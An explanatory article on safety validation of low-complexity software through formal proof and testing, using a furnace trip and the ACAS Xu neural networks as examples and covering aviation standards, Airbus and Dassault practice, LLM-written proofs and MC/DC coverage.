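# Formal Methods and Testing in the Safety Validation of Simple Software, and Their Limits for Neural Networks

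## What safety validation has to show, and for which components

Safety validation means showing that a system is safe enough to use before anyone depends on it. Engineers do it for aircraft, railway signalling, medical devices and industrial plant, all of which now use software for many of the functions that keep people from harm.

Engineers get evidence about the safety of a small piece of software mainly from formal methods and testing. A formal method analyses every behaviour of a mathematical model of the system and produces either a proof that a requirement holds or a counterexample. Testing runs the actual program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Safety engineers normally want both, because a proof applies only to the model and tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

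Neural networks complicate safety validation because their behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than from instructions that a person wrote. Developers also want to use them in safety-critical systems. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, noted that great effort was already going into using them in autonomous vehicles and aircraft collision avoidance. How much of the established validation procedure carries over to neural networks depends on what that procedure has to show.

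### Verification and validation

Verification means showing that a component meets its stated requirements, while validation means showing that it is fit for its purpose in real use, which includes having the right requirements. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) makes the same distinction.

Suppose a program is required to shut a furnace down at 900 °C, but the tubes inside begin to fail at 850 °C. A program that meets this requirement passes verification, but the tubes still burst because the requirement is wrong. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, attributes most errors in aircraft software to incorrect requirements rather than to code that departs from them.

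Aviation documents use "validation" more narrowly. *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses it to mean checking that the requirements themselves are correct and complete.

### From a hazard to a running program

Safety work starts with harm and ends with machine code. For the furnace, the path runs as follows:

1. Hazard: the furnace overheats and a tube bursts.
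2. System requirement: cut off the fuel before the tubes reach the temperature at which they fail.
3. Software requirement: switch the shutdown output on when the temperature readings exceed a stated number.
4. Source code: the instructions that a programmer writes to meet the software requirement.
5. Executable: the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source code, and the only item on the list that actually runs.

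An error can enter at any step. Verification covers the steps from the software requirement to the executable, and validation covers the earlier ones. In practice, engineers check as they go. A late draft of the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety electronics (IEC, 1997) requires a demonstration at each phase, by analysis or tests, that the phase's results meet its requirements.

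Aircraft makers follow the same path at a larger scale. They list the aircraft's functions, work out what would happen if each one failed, and change the design to remove the worst outcomes or make them rarer. Failure includes doing the wrong thing or something nobody asked for, which Rushby notes is often more serious than stopping. They then analyse the systems and subsystems in the same way, until they reach components, such as software, whose insides they don't analyse for safety. From there, the safety argument depends on the programmers having been given the right requirements and the executable meeting them.

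In Rushby's example of fuel management, the software requirements specify exactly how to pump fuel between tanks. At the aircraft level, the engines must never run dry, and the weight of the fuel must never overload or unbalance the airframe. Code that follows the pumping rules perfectly can still starve an engine if the rules are wrong.

### How rare a failure has to be

How much evidence a regulator expects depends on what a failure would do. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, an August 2024 advisory circular for large aircraft, pairs each grade of severity with a tolerable frequency. The last column of the table gives the matching software assurance level from DO-178, the industry's guidance for airborne software.

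| Failure condition | Typical effect | Tolerable average rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, physical distress, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
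| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | about 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no limit | E |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ means one failure in a billion flight hours. Rushby derives it by assuming a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. Each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, so 100 conditions in all. If no such condition is to occur in the life of the fleet, each one can have a rate of no more than roughly one in 10⁷ × 100, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The accident record of an earlier generation of aircraft leads to the same number. Those aircraft had about one serious accident per million hours, and system failures caused around a tenth of them. Dividing the resulting rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour among the same 100 conditions gives 10⁻⁹ for each.

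Modern fleets are far larger than 100 aircraft, so the derivation is mostly a convention. The FAA treats the numbers as aids to engineering judgement, and a calculated catastrophic rate of up to 3 × 10⁻⁹ can still count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. Besides meeting the number, a design must ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however low the calculated probability of that failure.

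Failure-rate targets apply to software indirectly. DO-178 requires evidence that the software is correct rather than a measured failure rate. No practical test campaign can measure a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The higher levels require more evidence. DO-178B, the edition before the current DO-178C, had 66 objectives for Level A and 28 for Level D.

### What counts as low complexity

Proof and testing together can establish whether a component is safe only if people can understand it completely. Two standards define such a component.

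IEC 61508, the IEC's general standard for safety electronics, classes a safety-related system as "low complexity" if each of its parts has well-defined failure modes and "the behaviour of the system under fault conditions can be completely determined". The IEC draft uses this wording, as does the extract from the published standard in *What Is A Low Complexity E/E/PE Safety-Related System?*, a help page from the industrial controls maker Omron. A note in the draft adds that engineers may determine the behaviour by analysis, testing or both. In the IEC's example, a moving machine part presses a switch at the end of its travel, which opens a heavy relay and cuts the power to a motor. Such a system can fail in only a limited number of ways (a contact welds shut, a wire breaks, a spring sticks), and an engineer can trace the effect of each one.

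Aviation's counterpart for electronic hardware, DO-254, sorts devices into "simple" and "complex". Under the FAA's definition, a device is simple only if a "comprehensive combination of deterministic tests and analyses" can ensure that it performs correctly in all foreseeable operating conditions, with no anomalous behaviour. EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)*, the European regulator's equivalent, sets the same criterion.

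Neither definition mentions size. The FAA judges simplicity by the number of functions and interfaces, how simple they are, how many internal states the device has and how it moves between them, and whether its blocks work independently. An engineer can check independent blocks one at a time. Without that independence, the FAA points out, a device made entirely of simple items may still be complex. So a thousand lines of code that handle a thousand unrelated switches may be easier to check than forty lines that all affect one another.

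The IEC definition focuses on behaviour under faults, while DO-254's focuses on correct behaviour across all operating conditions. From here on, a low-complexity component is one that satisfies both definitions, so analysis and test can completely determine its behaviour, including under faults.

### A furnace trip

A "trip" is a protective shutdown. The one used as an example here cuts off a furnace's fuel when the furnace gets too hot. It performs what the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) calls a safety function, which means it detects the onset of a hazard and brings the plant to a safe state.

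Three sensors measure the temperature. Each reports a 12-bit number, that is, a whole number from 0 to 4,095. The software compares each reading with a fixed limit and sets a value called "hot" to true if at least two of the three are above it. Safety engineers call this two-out-of-three voting. Its purpose is that one broken sensor can neither shut the furnace down for nothing nor block a shutdown that the furnace needs. The rule for the output is then

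trip = (hot OR manual) AND armed

where "manual" is an emergency button and "armed" is a switch that enables the protection. The output also has a latch: once the trip has fired, it stays on until an operator resets it, even if the temperature falls again.

The trip's whole program might take thirty lines, and its logic is about as simple as useful safety software gets. Strictly, the IEC's label fits this logic better when it is built from relays than when it runs on a microprocessor, because the current edition of the standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), gives programmable electronics as its example of relatively complex equipment. The processor needs its own safety argument.

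### A neural network that avoids collisions

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its traditional form uses the positions and speeds of two aircraft to look up what to do in a very large table. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) recounts that developers built a set of neural networks to approximate the table because it took up too much memory and took too long to search. These networks were an early prototype, and researchers have since used them as a standard test case.

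Each network has five inputs, which *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) lists as the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles that describe the encounter, and the two aircraft's speeds. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the best score. It selects one of 45 networks to run based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) lists five possible previous advisories and nine time values, with one network for each combination.

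The network has 300 neurons between its inputs and outputs, in six layers of fifty. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a fixed number called a weight, adds the products, and then adds another fixed number called the bias. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron then replaces the result with zero if it is negative and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). For example, with inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 1, the sum is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so the output is 0. With inputs 4 and 1 and the same weights and bias, the sum is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, so the output is 2.

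Training sets the weights, which start at arbitrary values. An algorithm runs the network on an example with a known right answer, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over a great many examples. For ACAS Xu, the table supplied the right answers. The developers then hope that the network generalises, meaning that it also behaves correctly on inputs that were not among the examples.

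The network has 13,000 weights and 305 biases, which agrees with the figure of roughly 13,000 parameters in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022). Nobody chose the parameter values individually, and a reviewer cannot trace any one of them to a requirement. Yet the code that does the arithmetic is about as short as the furnace trip's, so the two components would look alike by line count.

### Why testing every input is not enough

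The obvious way to determine a component's behaviour completely is to test every possible input. For the trip, three 12-bit readings give 2³⁶ combinations, about 69 billion, which would take 19 hours to test at one microsecond each. The emergency button, the arming switch and the reset each double the count, so the full test would take a little over six days, which is tedious but possible.

However, the trip's latch is a form of memory, so the current output depends on what happened earlier. A programming mistake could add unintended memory, such as a stale reading left in a variable. A tester who doesn't examine the code cannot rule this out, and so has to test sequences of readings. Two successive readings have 2⁷² combinations, and testing them all at a microsecond each would take about 150 million years. A real furnace produces many thousands of readings between shutdowns.

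Analysing the code reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose the analysis shows that the program compares each reading with the limit separately, passes on only the three yes-or-no results, and stores no state except the latch. Then 4,096 tests fully check each sensor's comparison, for a total of 12,288. The rest of the logic depends on seven yes-or-no values, which give 128 cases: the three comparisons, the button, the arming switch, the reset and the latch. If the analysis is right, about 12,400 tests replace 150 million years of testing. This is what DO-254 means by a combination of tests and analyses, and it is why the trip counts as low complexity although testing alone could not show it.

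The ACAS Xu network has no such shortcut. Rounding its five inputs to 12 bits each would still leave 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about 36,500 years of testing for one network out of 45. The inputs also can't be tested separately, because every neuron in the first layer combines all five and every later neuron combines the outputs of the fifty before it. The problem can be divided into cases, since each ReLU neuron either passes on its sum or returns zero. Two neurons give at most four cases, which a person can work through on paper, but 300 neurons give up to 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks with a tool that avoids most of the cases, but they judged it impossible to reason about large networks by hand.

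## Proving that simple code meets its requirements

Once engineers have settled the software requirements, they can try to prove that the code meets them. They write each requirement in a form a tool can process, state the assumptions behind it, choose a kind of analysis, run it and interpret the result. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) explains that under DO-333, the formal methods supplement published with DO-178C in 2011, a model counts as formal if its notation has a mathematically defined grammar and meaning.

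### The contract

Engineers usually write the requirement for one function of a program as a contract. The precondition states what must be true when the function starts, and the postcondition states what must be true when it ends. C.A.R. Hoare introduced the idea in 1969 as a way to reason about programs, and Bertrand Meyer built contracts into the programming language Eiffel in the mid-1980s. Each condition must be either true or false for any given values, so "shut down promptly if the furnace overheats" is too vague.

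The furnace trip's program runs over and over, say ten times a second. Each run reads the inputs once and sets the output. Let a, b and c be the three temperature readings and L the limit. A "demand" for a shutdown exists when the trip's rule, (hot OR manual) AND armed, is true. The contract for one run is then:

- Precondition: a, b and c are whole numbers from 0 to 4,095, and L is a whole number from 0 to 4,094.
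- Postcondition, demand: if there is a demand, the trip output is on.
- Postcondition, latch: if there is no demand, the latch was on before the run and nobody is pressing reset, the trip output is on.
- Postcondition, otherwise: in every other case the trip output is off.

L can be at most 4,094 because a 12-bit reading cannot exceed 4,095, so a trip with L set to 4,095 would never fire on temperature. The "otherwise" clause is easy to leave out, but without it, a program that keeps the fuel off permanently would meet the contract.

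The contract also depends on assumptions about the world outside the function. The sensors must measure the temperature of the tubes and not of a cooler spot nearby. The program must run ten times a second, and no other program on the processor may overwrite the latch. A proof tool assumes all of this. Moy and Ledinot list this dependence on assumptions as a difference from testing and say that engineers must know, understand and justify every assumption. If someone later fits a converter that can deliver a reading of 5,000, the old proof doesn't cover that reading.

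### A proof that fails

DO-333 recognises three families of formal analysis: deductive proof, model checking and abstract interpretation. Deductive proof fits this contract best because the contract describes the result of one short function. A deductive tool translates the program and its contract into logical formulas and tries to prove that the program meets the contract.

Suppose a programmer has written the end of the trip program like this:

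```
if demand then latch := true
if reset  then latch := false
trip := latch
```

The program's first two lines are in the wrong order, but it still passes the obvious tests. The trip fires when the furnace gets hot, stays on when the furnace cools, and clears when the operator presses reset.

Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, describe how a deductive tool works backwards through a program from its postcondition, calculating what must be true before each line for the postcondition to hold at the end. This calculation is fully automatic. A theorem prover then tries to show that the precondition guarantees the condition calculated for the start of the program, and the user often has to help.

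For the demand clause ("if there is a demand, the trip output is on"), the calculation goes as follows:

1. Before the line `trip := latch`, the latch must be on if there is a demand.
2. Before the reset line, there are two cases. If somebody is pressing reset, the line turns the latch off, so the clause can hold only if there is no demand. If nobody is pressing reset, the latch keeps its value, so it must already be on if there is a demand.
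3. Before the demand line, the case without a reset needs nothing more, because the demand line turns the latch on. The case with a reset still requires that there is no demand.

The remaining condition is NOT (demand AND reset). The precondition would have to guarantee that a demand and a reset never occur together, but it doesn't mention the reset button. So the proof fails, and the prover can supply a counterexample that shows why: a = 3,000, b = 3,010, c = 2,990, L = 2,800, manual off, armed on, reset on. An engineer who traces these values through the three lines will find that the latch turns on and then off, so fuel flows into an overheated furnace.

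If the operator holds the button for half a second, the furnace gets fuel for five runs. A reset contact that welds shut is worse, because the latch then ends every run in the off position and the furnace has no protection.

Swapping the two lines repairs the program. The demand line now comes last, so the latch is always on after a demand, and the demand clause holds without relying on the precondition. The other two clauses also hold, because without a demand the latch keeps its old value unless somebody presses reset, which turns it off. The proof covers every combination of readings. It also covers sequences of readings of any length, because each run starts with the latch as the previous run left it, and the contract holds for either starting position.

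An engineer could also make the proof succeed without fixing the code, by adding "nobody presses reset during a demand" to the precondition. The tool would then accept the faulty program, and the safety of the furnace would depend on the operator. That might be acceptable if a mechanical interlock blocked the button, but then somebody would have to show that the interlock works. A reviewer should therefore read the preconditions at least as carefully as the result.

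Failed proofs of harder code are often less informative. The code or the contract may be wrong, or the prover may have run out of time on a true formula. Caveat, the deductive tool that Airbus uses, has an interactive mode in which an engineer can transform the remaining formula step by step until it reduces to "true" or the engineer sees why it can't.

### Model checking and state explosion

A model checker starts from a system's initial state and explores every state that any sequence of inputs can lead to. A state consists of all the values the system stores. The method suits requirements about the order of events, such as "once the trip has fired, the fuel stays off for as long as the demand lasts". Engineers write these requirements in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic.

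For the faulty trip, a model checker would return a short counterexample. In the first run, two readings are above the limit, so the latch goes on and the fuel stops. In the second run, the furnace is still hot, but the operator presses reset and the fuel flows again. An operator who has never seen the code can understand this sequence.

The trip has only two states, latch on and latch off. Suppose the engineers add a filter that reduces electrical noise by averaging the last ten readings from each of the three sensors. The program then stores thirty readings of 12 bits each, or 360 bits, and has at least 2³⁶⁰ possible states, a number with 109 digits. This growth is called state explosion, and in practice the tool may never finish because of it.

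Modern model checkers reduce the problem by describing huge sets of states with a single formula. Engineers can also simplify the model. The latch logic doesn't depend on how the program calculates the averages, so they can replace the filter with one input, "hot", that may change at any moment. The simplified model allows everything the real program can do and some things it can't, such as the furnace going from cold to hot and back within a fifth of a second. A proof about the simplified model therefore holds for the program, but a counterexample may show a sequence of events that could never happen.

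### Abstract interpretation and false alarms

Abstract interpretation takes this kind of simplification further and automates it. The analyser works through the program using sets of values instead of single values. In the simplest version, each set is an interval between a lowest and a highest value. Engineers mostly use the method to show that a program is free of run-time errors, such as reading past the end of an array or producing a number too large for its storage. They don't have to write contracts for this, since the rules of the programming language already define these errors.

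The filter contains such an error. To calculate an average, it adds up ten readings, each between 0 and 4,095, so the analyser calculates that the total is between 0 and 40,950. The program keeps the total in a signed 16-bit integer, which can hold at most 32,767, so the analyser reports a possible overflow. On a typical processor, a total that is too large wraps round to a negative number. Ten readings of 4,000 would give an average of about −2,550, and the trip would fail when the furnace was hottest. Averaging eight readings instead prevents the overflow, because their total is at most 8 × 4,095, or 32,760.

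A deductive tool could find the same error, but the engineer would normally have to supply a loop invariant, a statement that stays true however many times the loop has run. Here the invariant would be "after i readings, the total is between 0 and 4,095 × i". *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), from the developers of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, describes such annotations as a barrier to wider use because they require logic that most software developers have never studied.

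Intervals can cause false alarms. Suppose the program also checks whether the sensors agree, by subtracting the lowest of the three readings from the highest. The result can't be negative, but the analyser has only the interval 0 to 4,095 for each of the two numbers, and no record that one is at least as large as the other. It calculates that the difference lies between −4,095 and 4,095, and warns about a negative value that can never occur. An engineer then has to investigate the warning and either justify it by hand or switch to an analysis that also tracks relations between variables.

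The analyser is sound, but it can raise false alarms. Its intervals contain every value that can occur, so if it reports no overflow, there is none. Computability theory rules out a tool that handles every program automatically, always finishes, never misses an error and never raises a false alarm. Many everyday bug-finding tools miss some errors to keep the number of warnings down. DO-178C doesn't allow this when a tool's result is to count as verification, so the methods used for that purpose have other drawbacks. Deductive proof takes human effort, model checking takes a lot of running time, and abstract interpretation raises false alarms.

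The number of false alarms depends on how well the analyser fits the program. The developers of the analyser Astrée specialised it for control programs generated from graphical models. Souyris and colleagues reported in 2009 that it produced almost no false alarms on such programs and analysed 500,000 lines of code in an acceptable time.

Abstract interpretation can also justify some of the assumptions in a contract. A tool called aiT analyzes the executable using a model of the processor and calculates an upper bound on how long a task can take. For the furnace trip, such a bound would support the assumption that the program can run ten times a second. The bound can be higher than necessary, which is the equivalent of a false alarm.

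### What aircraft makers have proved

Aircraft makers have a strong financial reason to look for alternatives to testing. Moy and Ledinot cite an estimate that projects under DO-178B could spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development work.

Airbus began moving formal tools from its research projects to its software teams in 2001 and has used Caveat in development since 2002. It calls its main technique unit proof, after the unit tests it replaces. While designing the software, an engineer writes a contract for each function and lists the data the function may read and write. The function itself is produced in C in a separate step. Caveat then extracts the data flow from the code, for the engineer to compare with the design, and tries to prove that the code meets the contract. Unit proof has replaced some of the unit testing of critical software on the A380 and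 A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. DO-178B did not provide for this substitution, so Airbus had to get the certification authorities to accept unit proof as an alternative way to comply. DO-178C and DO-333 now support it fully.

Airbus supplements unit proof with other checks. The tool proves each function separately and uses stand-ins for the functions it calls, so it can't detect that one function returns an average while its caller expects a maximum. Airbus looks for such mistakes with integration tests, and by 2009 it was also developing "integration proof", which covers a function together with everything it calls. It kept each group of functions smaller than a whole program so that most of the proofs would still run automatically. Airbus also analyses the compiler's output, because a proof about C code may not apply to the compiled program if the compiler changes what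 the code does.

Dassault Aviation has used formal methods experimentally since 2004 on the flight control software of its Falcon business jets. A generator produces the C code from a graphical model, in units of about 50,000 lines. The engineers wanted to show that a few hundred assertions hold even when the inputs are abnormal. About 90% of these are simple range limits, for example on the numbers passed to a mathematical library. Abstract interpretation proved roughly 85% of the assertions, and deductive proof handled the rest. Both analyses ran on the Frama-C platform, which let them share results.

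At Dassault, a specialist took about a month to set up the analysis, mostly to find a few extra assertions about the numerical library functions without which the analyser's intervals were too wide. The model verifiers could then repeat the analysis for each new version largely by themselves, which saved about a person-month per release after the first. The saving is relative to a manual analysis, since Dassault had never checked these assertions by testing. Moy and Ledinot consider the methods cost-effective at both companies, but Ledinot worked at Dassault and one of the co-authors at Airbus, so this judgement comes partly from the people who introduced the methods.

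No public account from either company shows all three families used on the same system, but NASA commissioned such an account in 2012 from Boeing and Rockwell Collins. Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies* applies theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a two-channel flight guidance system in three separate studies. The system compares the aircraft's actual motion with the intended motion and calculates the corrections. Each study shows which evidence its method produces for the verification objectives of DO-178C. The studies are teaching material for applicants and regulators, not a complete certification.

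### What makes code provable

The furnace trip and the Airbus functions have several things in common that make proof practical.

Every instruction in a simple program has an exact meaning. A tool can only reason about a program if somebody has defined mathematically what each expression in the language does, and astrangeattractor notes in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* that older languages such as COBOL may lack both such a definition and the tools to use it. C is difficult because it leaves the results of some operations undefined. The tools Caveat and Astrée accept only part of C.

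A tool can also analyze the code one function at a time. Suppose ten functions run one after another, each with twenty paths. Proving them separately means considering 200 paths, rather than up to 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, if they are treated as a single block. Contracts make this separation possible because the proof of one function can rely on another function's contract without examining its code. Storing few values also reduces the number of combinations to consider, as in the filter example.

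Finally, each part of the code has its own requirement. Airbus writes its low-level requirements so that each design unit corresponds to one function or module in the code. If a proof fails, the engineer knows which few lines to check and what they were supposed to do. The neurons in the ACAS Xu network have no requirements of their own, so nobody can write contracts for them, even though the network's arithmetic also has an exact meaning.

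### The falling cost of proof

For larger programs, proof has traditionally cost more than most projects could afford. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs on a computer may do. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), its developers needed 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. That is about two lines of C per working day, with 23 lines of proof for each line of C. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that it translates correctly, needed less proof per line of code. According to Dafny, its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

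Large language models (LLMs) are changing this because they can write proofs, and it does little harm if many of their attempts are wrong. A proof checker, a small program separate from the model, checks each step and rejects any proof that contains an error, and the model then tries again. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls writing proofs one of the best applications for LLMs.

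The largest result so far came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a project with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The work took a few weeks and produced 180 million lines of proofs (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), an average of about 1.5 million per library.

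EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out what the proofs cover:

- **Code:** 239 entry points, which are the places where existing fuzz tests call into the libraries. Code that these tests can't reach is outside the proofs.
- **Property:** the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.
- **Inputs:** every input smaller than 64 MB.
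- **Environment:** a single-threaded program, compiled for RISC-V processors with all its library code built in, running with a fixed amount of memory on a mathematical model of Linux.

Within those bounds, the proofs cover every input of up to 64 MB, which is more than any fuzzer can try. They also exposed errors. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists several that years of testing had missed, including one in an image decoder that appears only with an input of around 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude repaired the errors it found and proved the corrected versions.

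But this property is much weaker than the furnace trip's contract. An image decoder that always produced a blank picture could satisfy it, unless the fuzz test included an assertion about the picture. The faulty trip program could also satisfy it, because that program never crashes, even though it turns the fuel back on at the wrong moment. The developers of seL4 proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is one reason why their 20 person-years of effort can't be compared directly with the few weeks spent on the weaker property.

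The same project also reduced the need to trust the compiler, by proving properties of the compiled program directly. This is comparatively easy for RISC-V, but most servers and desktop computers have x86 processors, whose instruction set is harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof that covers the complete run of one x86 program under Linux, including the standard C library inside the program. Experts guided the AI models that helped build the proof.

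As proofs become easier to produce, a larger share of the work goes into deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck is already writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells this service, but an experiment by Anthropic points to the same conclusion. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 searched for 21 known logic errors in four open-source projects by writing informal correctness proofs, without a proof checker. It found eight when given only the source code, and all 21 when the researchers also supplied the rule that the code was supposed to obey.

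For the furnace trip, that rule fits in four lines, and an engineer who knows the furnace can write it in an afternoon. The proof would still not cover the parts of the system that it takes for granted. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fuzzed a version of the compression library zlib that had a proof of correctness in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run, which the proof had assumed to be correct.

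## What testing adds to a proof

A proof about source code depends on many things outside that code, as the overflow in Lean's runtime shows. Engineers who have proved a program correct still test it, partly to check the proof's assumptions and partly to find behaviour that the requirements don't cover.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof of the furnace trip depends on at least five assumptions, and each calls for a different test:

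| Assumption | How it could be false | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler translates the code correctly | The executable skips the comparison for the third sensor | Run the tests on the executable, on the final processor |
| The processor works and is fast enough | A run sometimes takes longer than a tenth of a second | Time the program on the final hardware under its heaviest load |
| The readings lie between 0 and 4,095 and follow the temperature | A replacement converter delivers 5,000, or a broken wire reads 0 | Feed in known voltages within and beyond the range, and disconnect each sensor in turn |
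| The rest of the system does its part | The fuel valve is wired so that "trip on" opens it | Fire the trip and check that the fuel stops |
| The formal requirements include everything that matters | No clause limits how long the fuel may take to stop | Heat a sensor and measure the delay until the fuel stops |

If the valve were wired backwards, the proof would still be valid, but every trip would open the valve and feed the fire. A single test would find the mistake. But tests check an assumption only under the conditions that somebody tries. They cannot show that another program never overwrites the latch, so engineers need memory protection in the processor, or an analysis of the other programs, to support that assumption.

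seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives a similar list for the verified kernel. On ARM processors it includes about 340 lines of assembly code, and it also includes about 1,200 lines that start the kernel up. The developers review both by hand. The hardware must work as the model predicts, and no device that can write directly to memory may overwrite the kernel. The list is useful because it is short: a reviewer can concentrate on a few specific items instead of thousands of lines of code.

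Airbus kept integration testing for similar reasons when unit proof replaced some of its unit tests. Its engineers write the high-level requirements in ordinary language, which a prover can't use. Integration tests also check timing and hardware behaviour, which the C code doesn't describe. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort than unit testing, even with this additional work.

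### From source code to executable

Compilers and tools that check programs contain errors. In December 2026, Help Net Security reported that Anthropic's researchers had used LLMs to find previously undisclosed bugs in the Rust compiler and in the Linux eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them.

An aircraft maker could qualify its compiler, which means showing the regulator that the compiler is trustworthy enough to replace other checks. Few do, because it takes so much effort. Rushby gives this as one reason DO-178 requires extensive testing of the executable. Engineers also trace the compiler's output back to the source code. They make this easier by avoiding language features that complicate the translation and choosing compiler settings that preserve the program's structure. Any machine code they can't trace to the source needs its own verification.

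Another option is to prove properties of the executable. For seL4 on some processors, an automatic tool checks the compiled kernel against the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Zellic's x86 proof of October 2026 works on the executable from the start. Leip explains that it applies only if the program is single-threaded and contains all its library code, the processor matches the one in the developers' test machine, Linux never refuses a request for memory, and nothing outside the program interferes with it. The theorem also allows the program to crash while the C library is starting up, before the program's own code begins.

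Proofs at this level have to account for a lot of code that the programmer never sees. On the processor Zellic chose, the C library's routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions, while the same routine in a simpler library on RISC-V has 14.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, proved properties of the compiled kernel of xv6, a small teaching operating system, on a detailed model of a RISC-V computer. The work took 102 days with the help of AI agents and exposed 11 bugs in xv6. It also exposed an error in the processor model, which had been adopted by RISC-V International, the organization that maintains the instruction set. A proof about an executable doesn't have to assume that the compiler is correct, but it still assumes that the processor model is accurate, so engineers still need tests on the real processor.

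### Tests that come from the requirements

In requirements-based testing, engineers derive each test's inputs and expected output from a requirement rather than from the code. Suppose the furnace's limit L is 2,800, the protection is armed and nobody is pressing the emergency button. Readings of 2,801, 2,801 and 2,800 must fire the trip because two are above the limit, but readings of 2,801, 2,800 and 2,800 must not. A program that checks whether readings are at least L, instead of above L, fails the second test.

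These are normal-range tests. DO-178 also calls for robustness tests, which check what the program does in abnormal circumstances, such as a reading of 5,000. The engineers first have to decide what the program should do with such a reading, because the test needs an expected output.

Tests for every requirement may still leave parts of the program untested. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, give three reasons: the requirements may omit some of the program's behaviour, they may be too coarse to exercise all of it, and the code may do things that nobody asked for. Engineers therefore measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the requirements-based tests have exercised. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong in the program.

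Under DO-178, a test added to fill such a gap has to come from a requirement, even if somebody has to write that requirement first. Reading the code that the existing tests didn't run and writing a test for it isn't enough, because a tester who works from the code tends to take its actual output as the correct one and can't discover a requirement that the programmer forgot.

DO-178 requires more test coverage at higher software levels. At levels A to C, tests must run every statement at least once. At levels A and B, every decision must also evaluate to both true and false during testing. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage.

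### MC/DC on the furnace trip

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests in which each condition, by itself, changes the outcome of the decision. The furnace's decision is trip = (A OR B) AND C, where A is "hot", B is the emergency button and C is the arming switch. Four tests are enough, provided that the tester clears the latch before each one:

| Test | A (hot) | B (manual) | C (armed) | Trip |
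|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | true | false | true | on |
| FFT | false | false | true | off |
| FTT | false | true | true | on |
| TFF | true | false | false | off |

Three pairs of tests show the effect of the three conditions:

- A: TFT and FFT differ only in whether the furnace is hot, and the trip changes from on to off.
- B: FTT and FFT differ only in the emergency button.
- C: TFT and TFF differ only in the arming switch.

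Testing every combination would take eight tests. A decision with n inputs has 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests. The saving is small for the furnace but can be much larger for decisions with more inputs. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in the software of five aircraft units from 1995. Four-fifths of the expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. With 36 inputs, testing every combination at 100 tests per second would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC might need only 37 tests.

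Weaker measures can miss obvious faults. Verifysoft's *Modified condition/decision coverage* shows that, for the same decision, two tests, TTT and FFF, are enough for every condition and the decision itself to take both values, true and false. A program that ignored the arming switch would pass both tests, and so would one that ignored the emergency button. The four MC/DC tests catch both faults, the first with TFF and the second with FTT.

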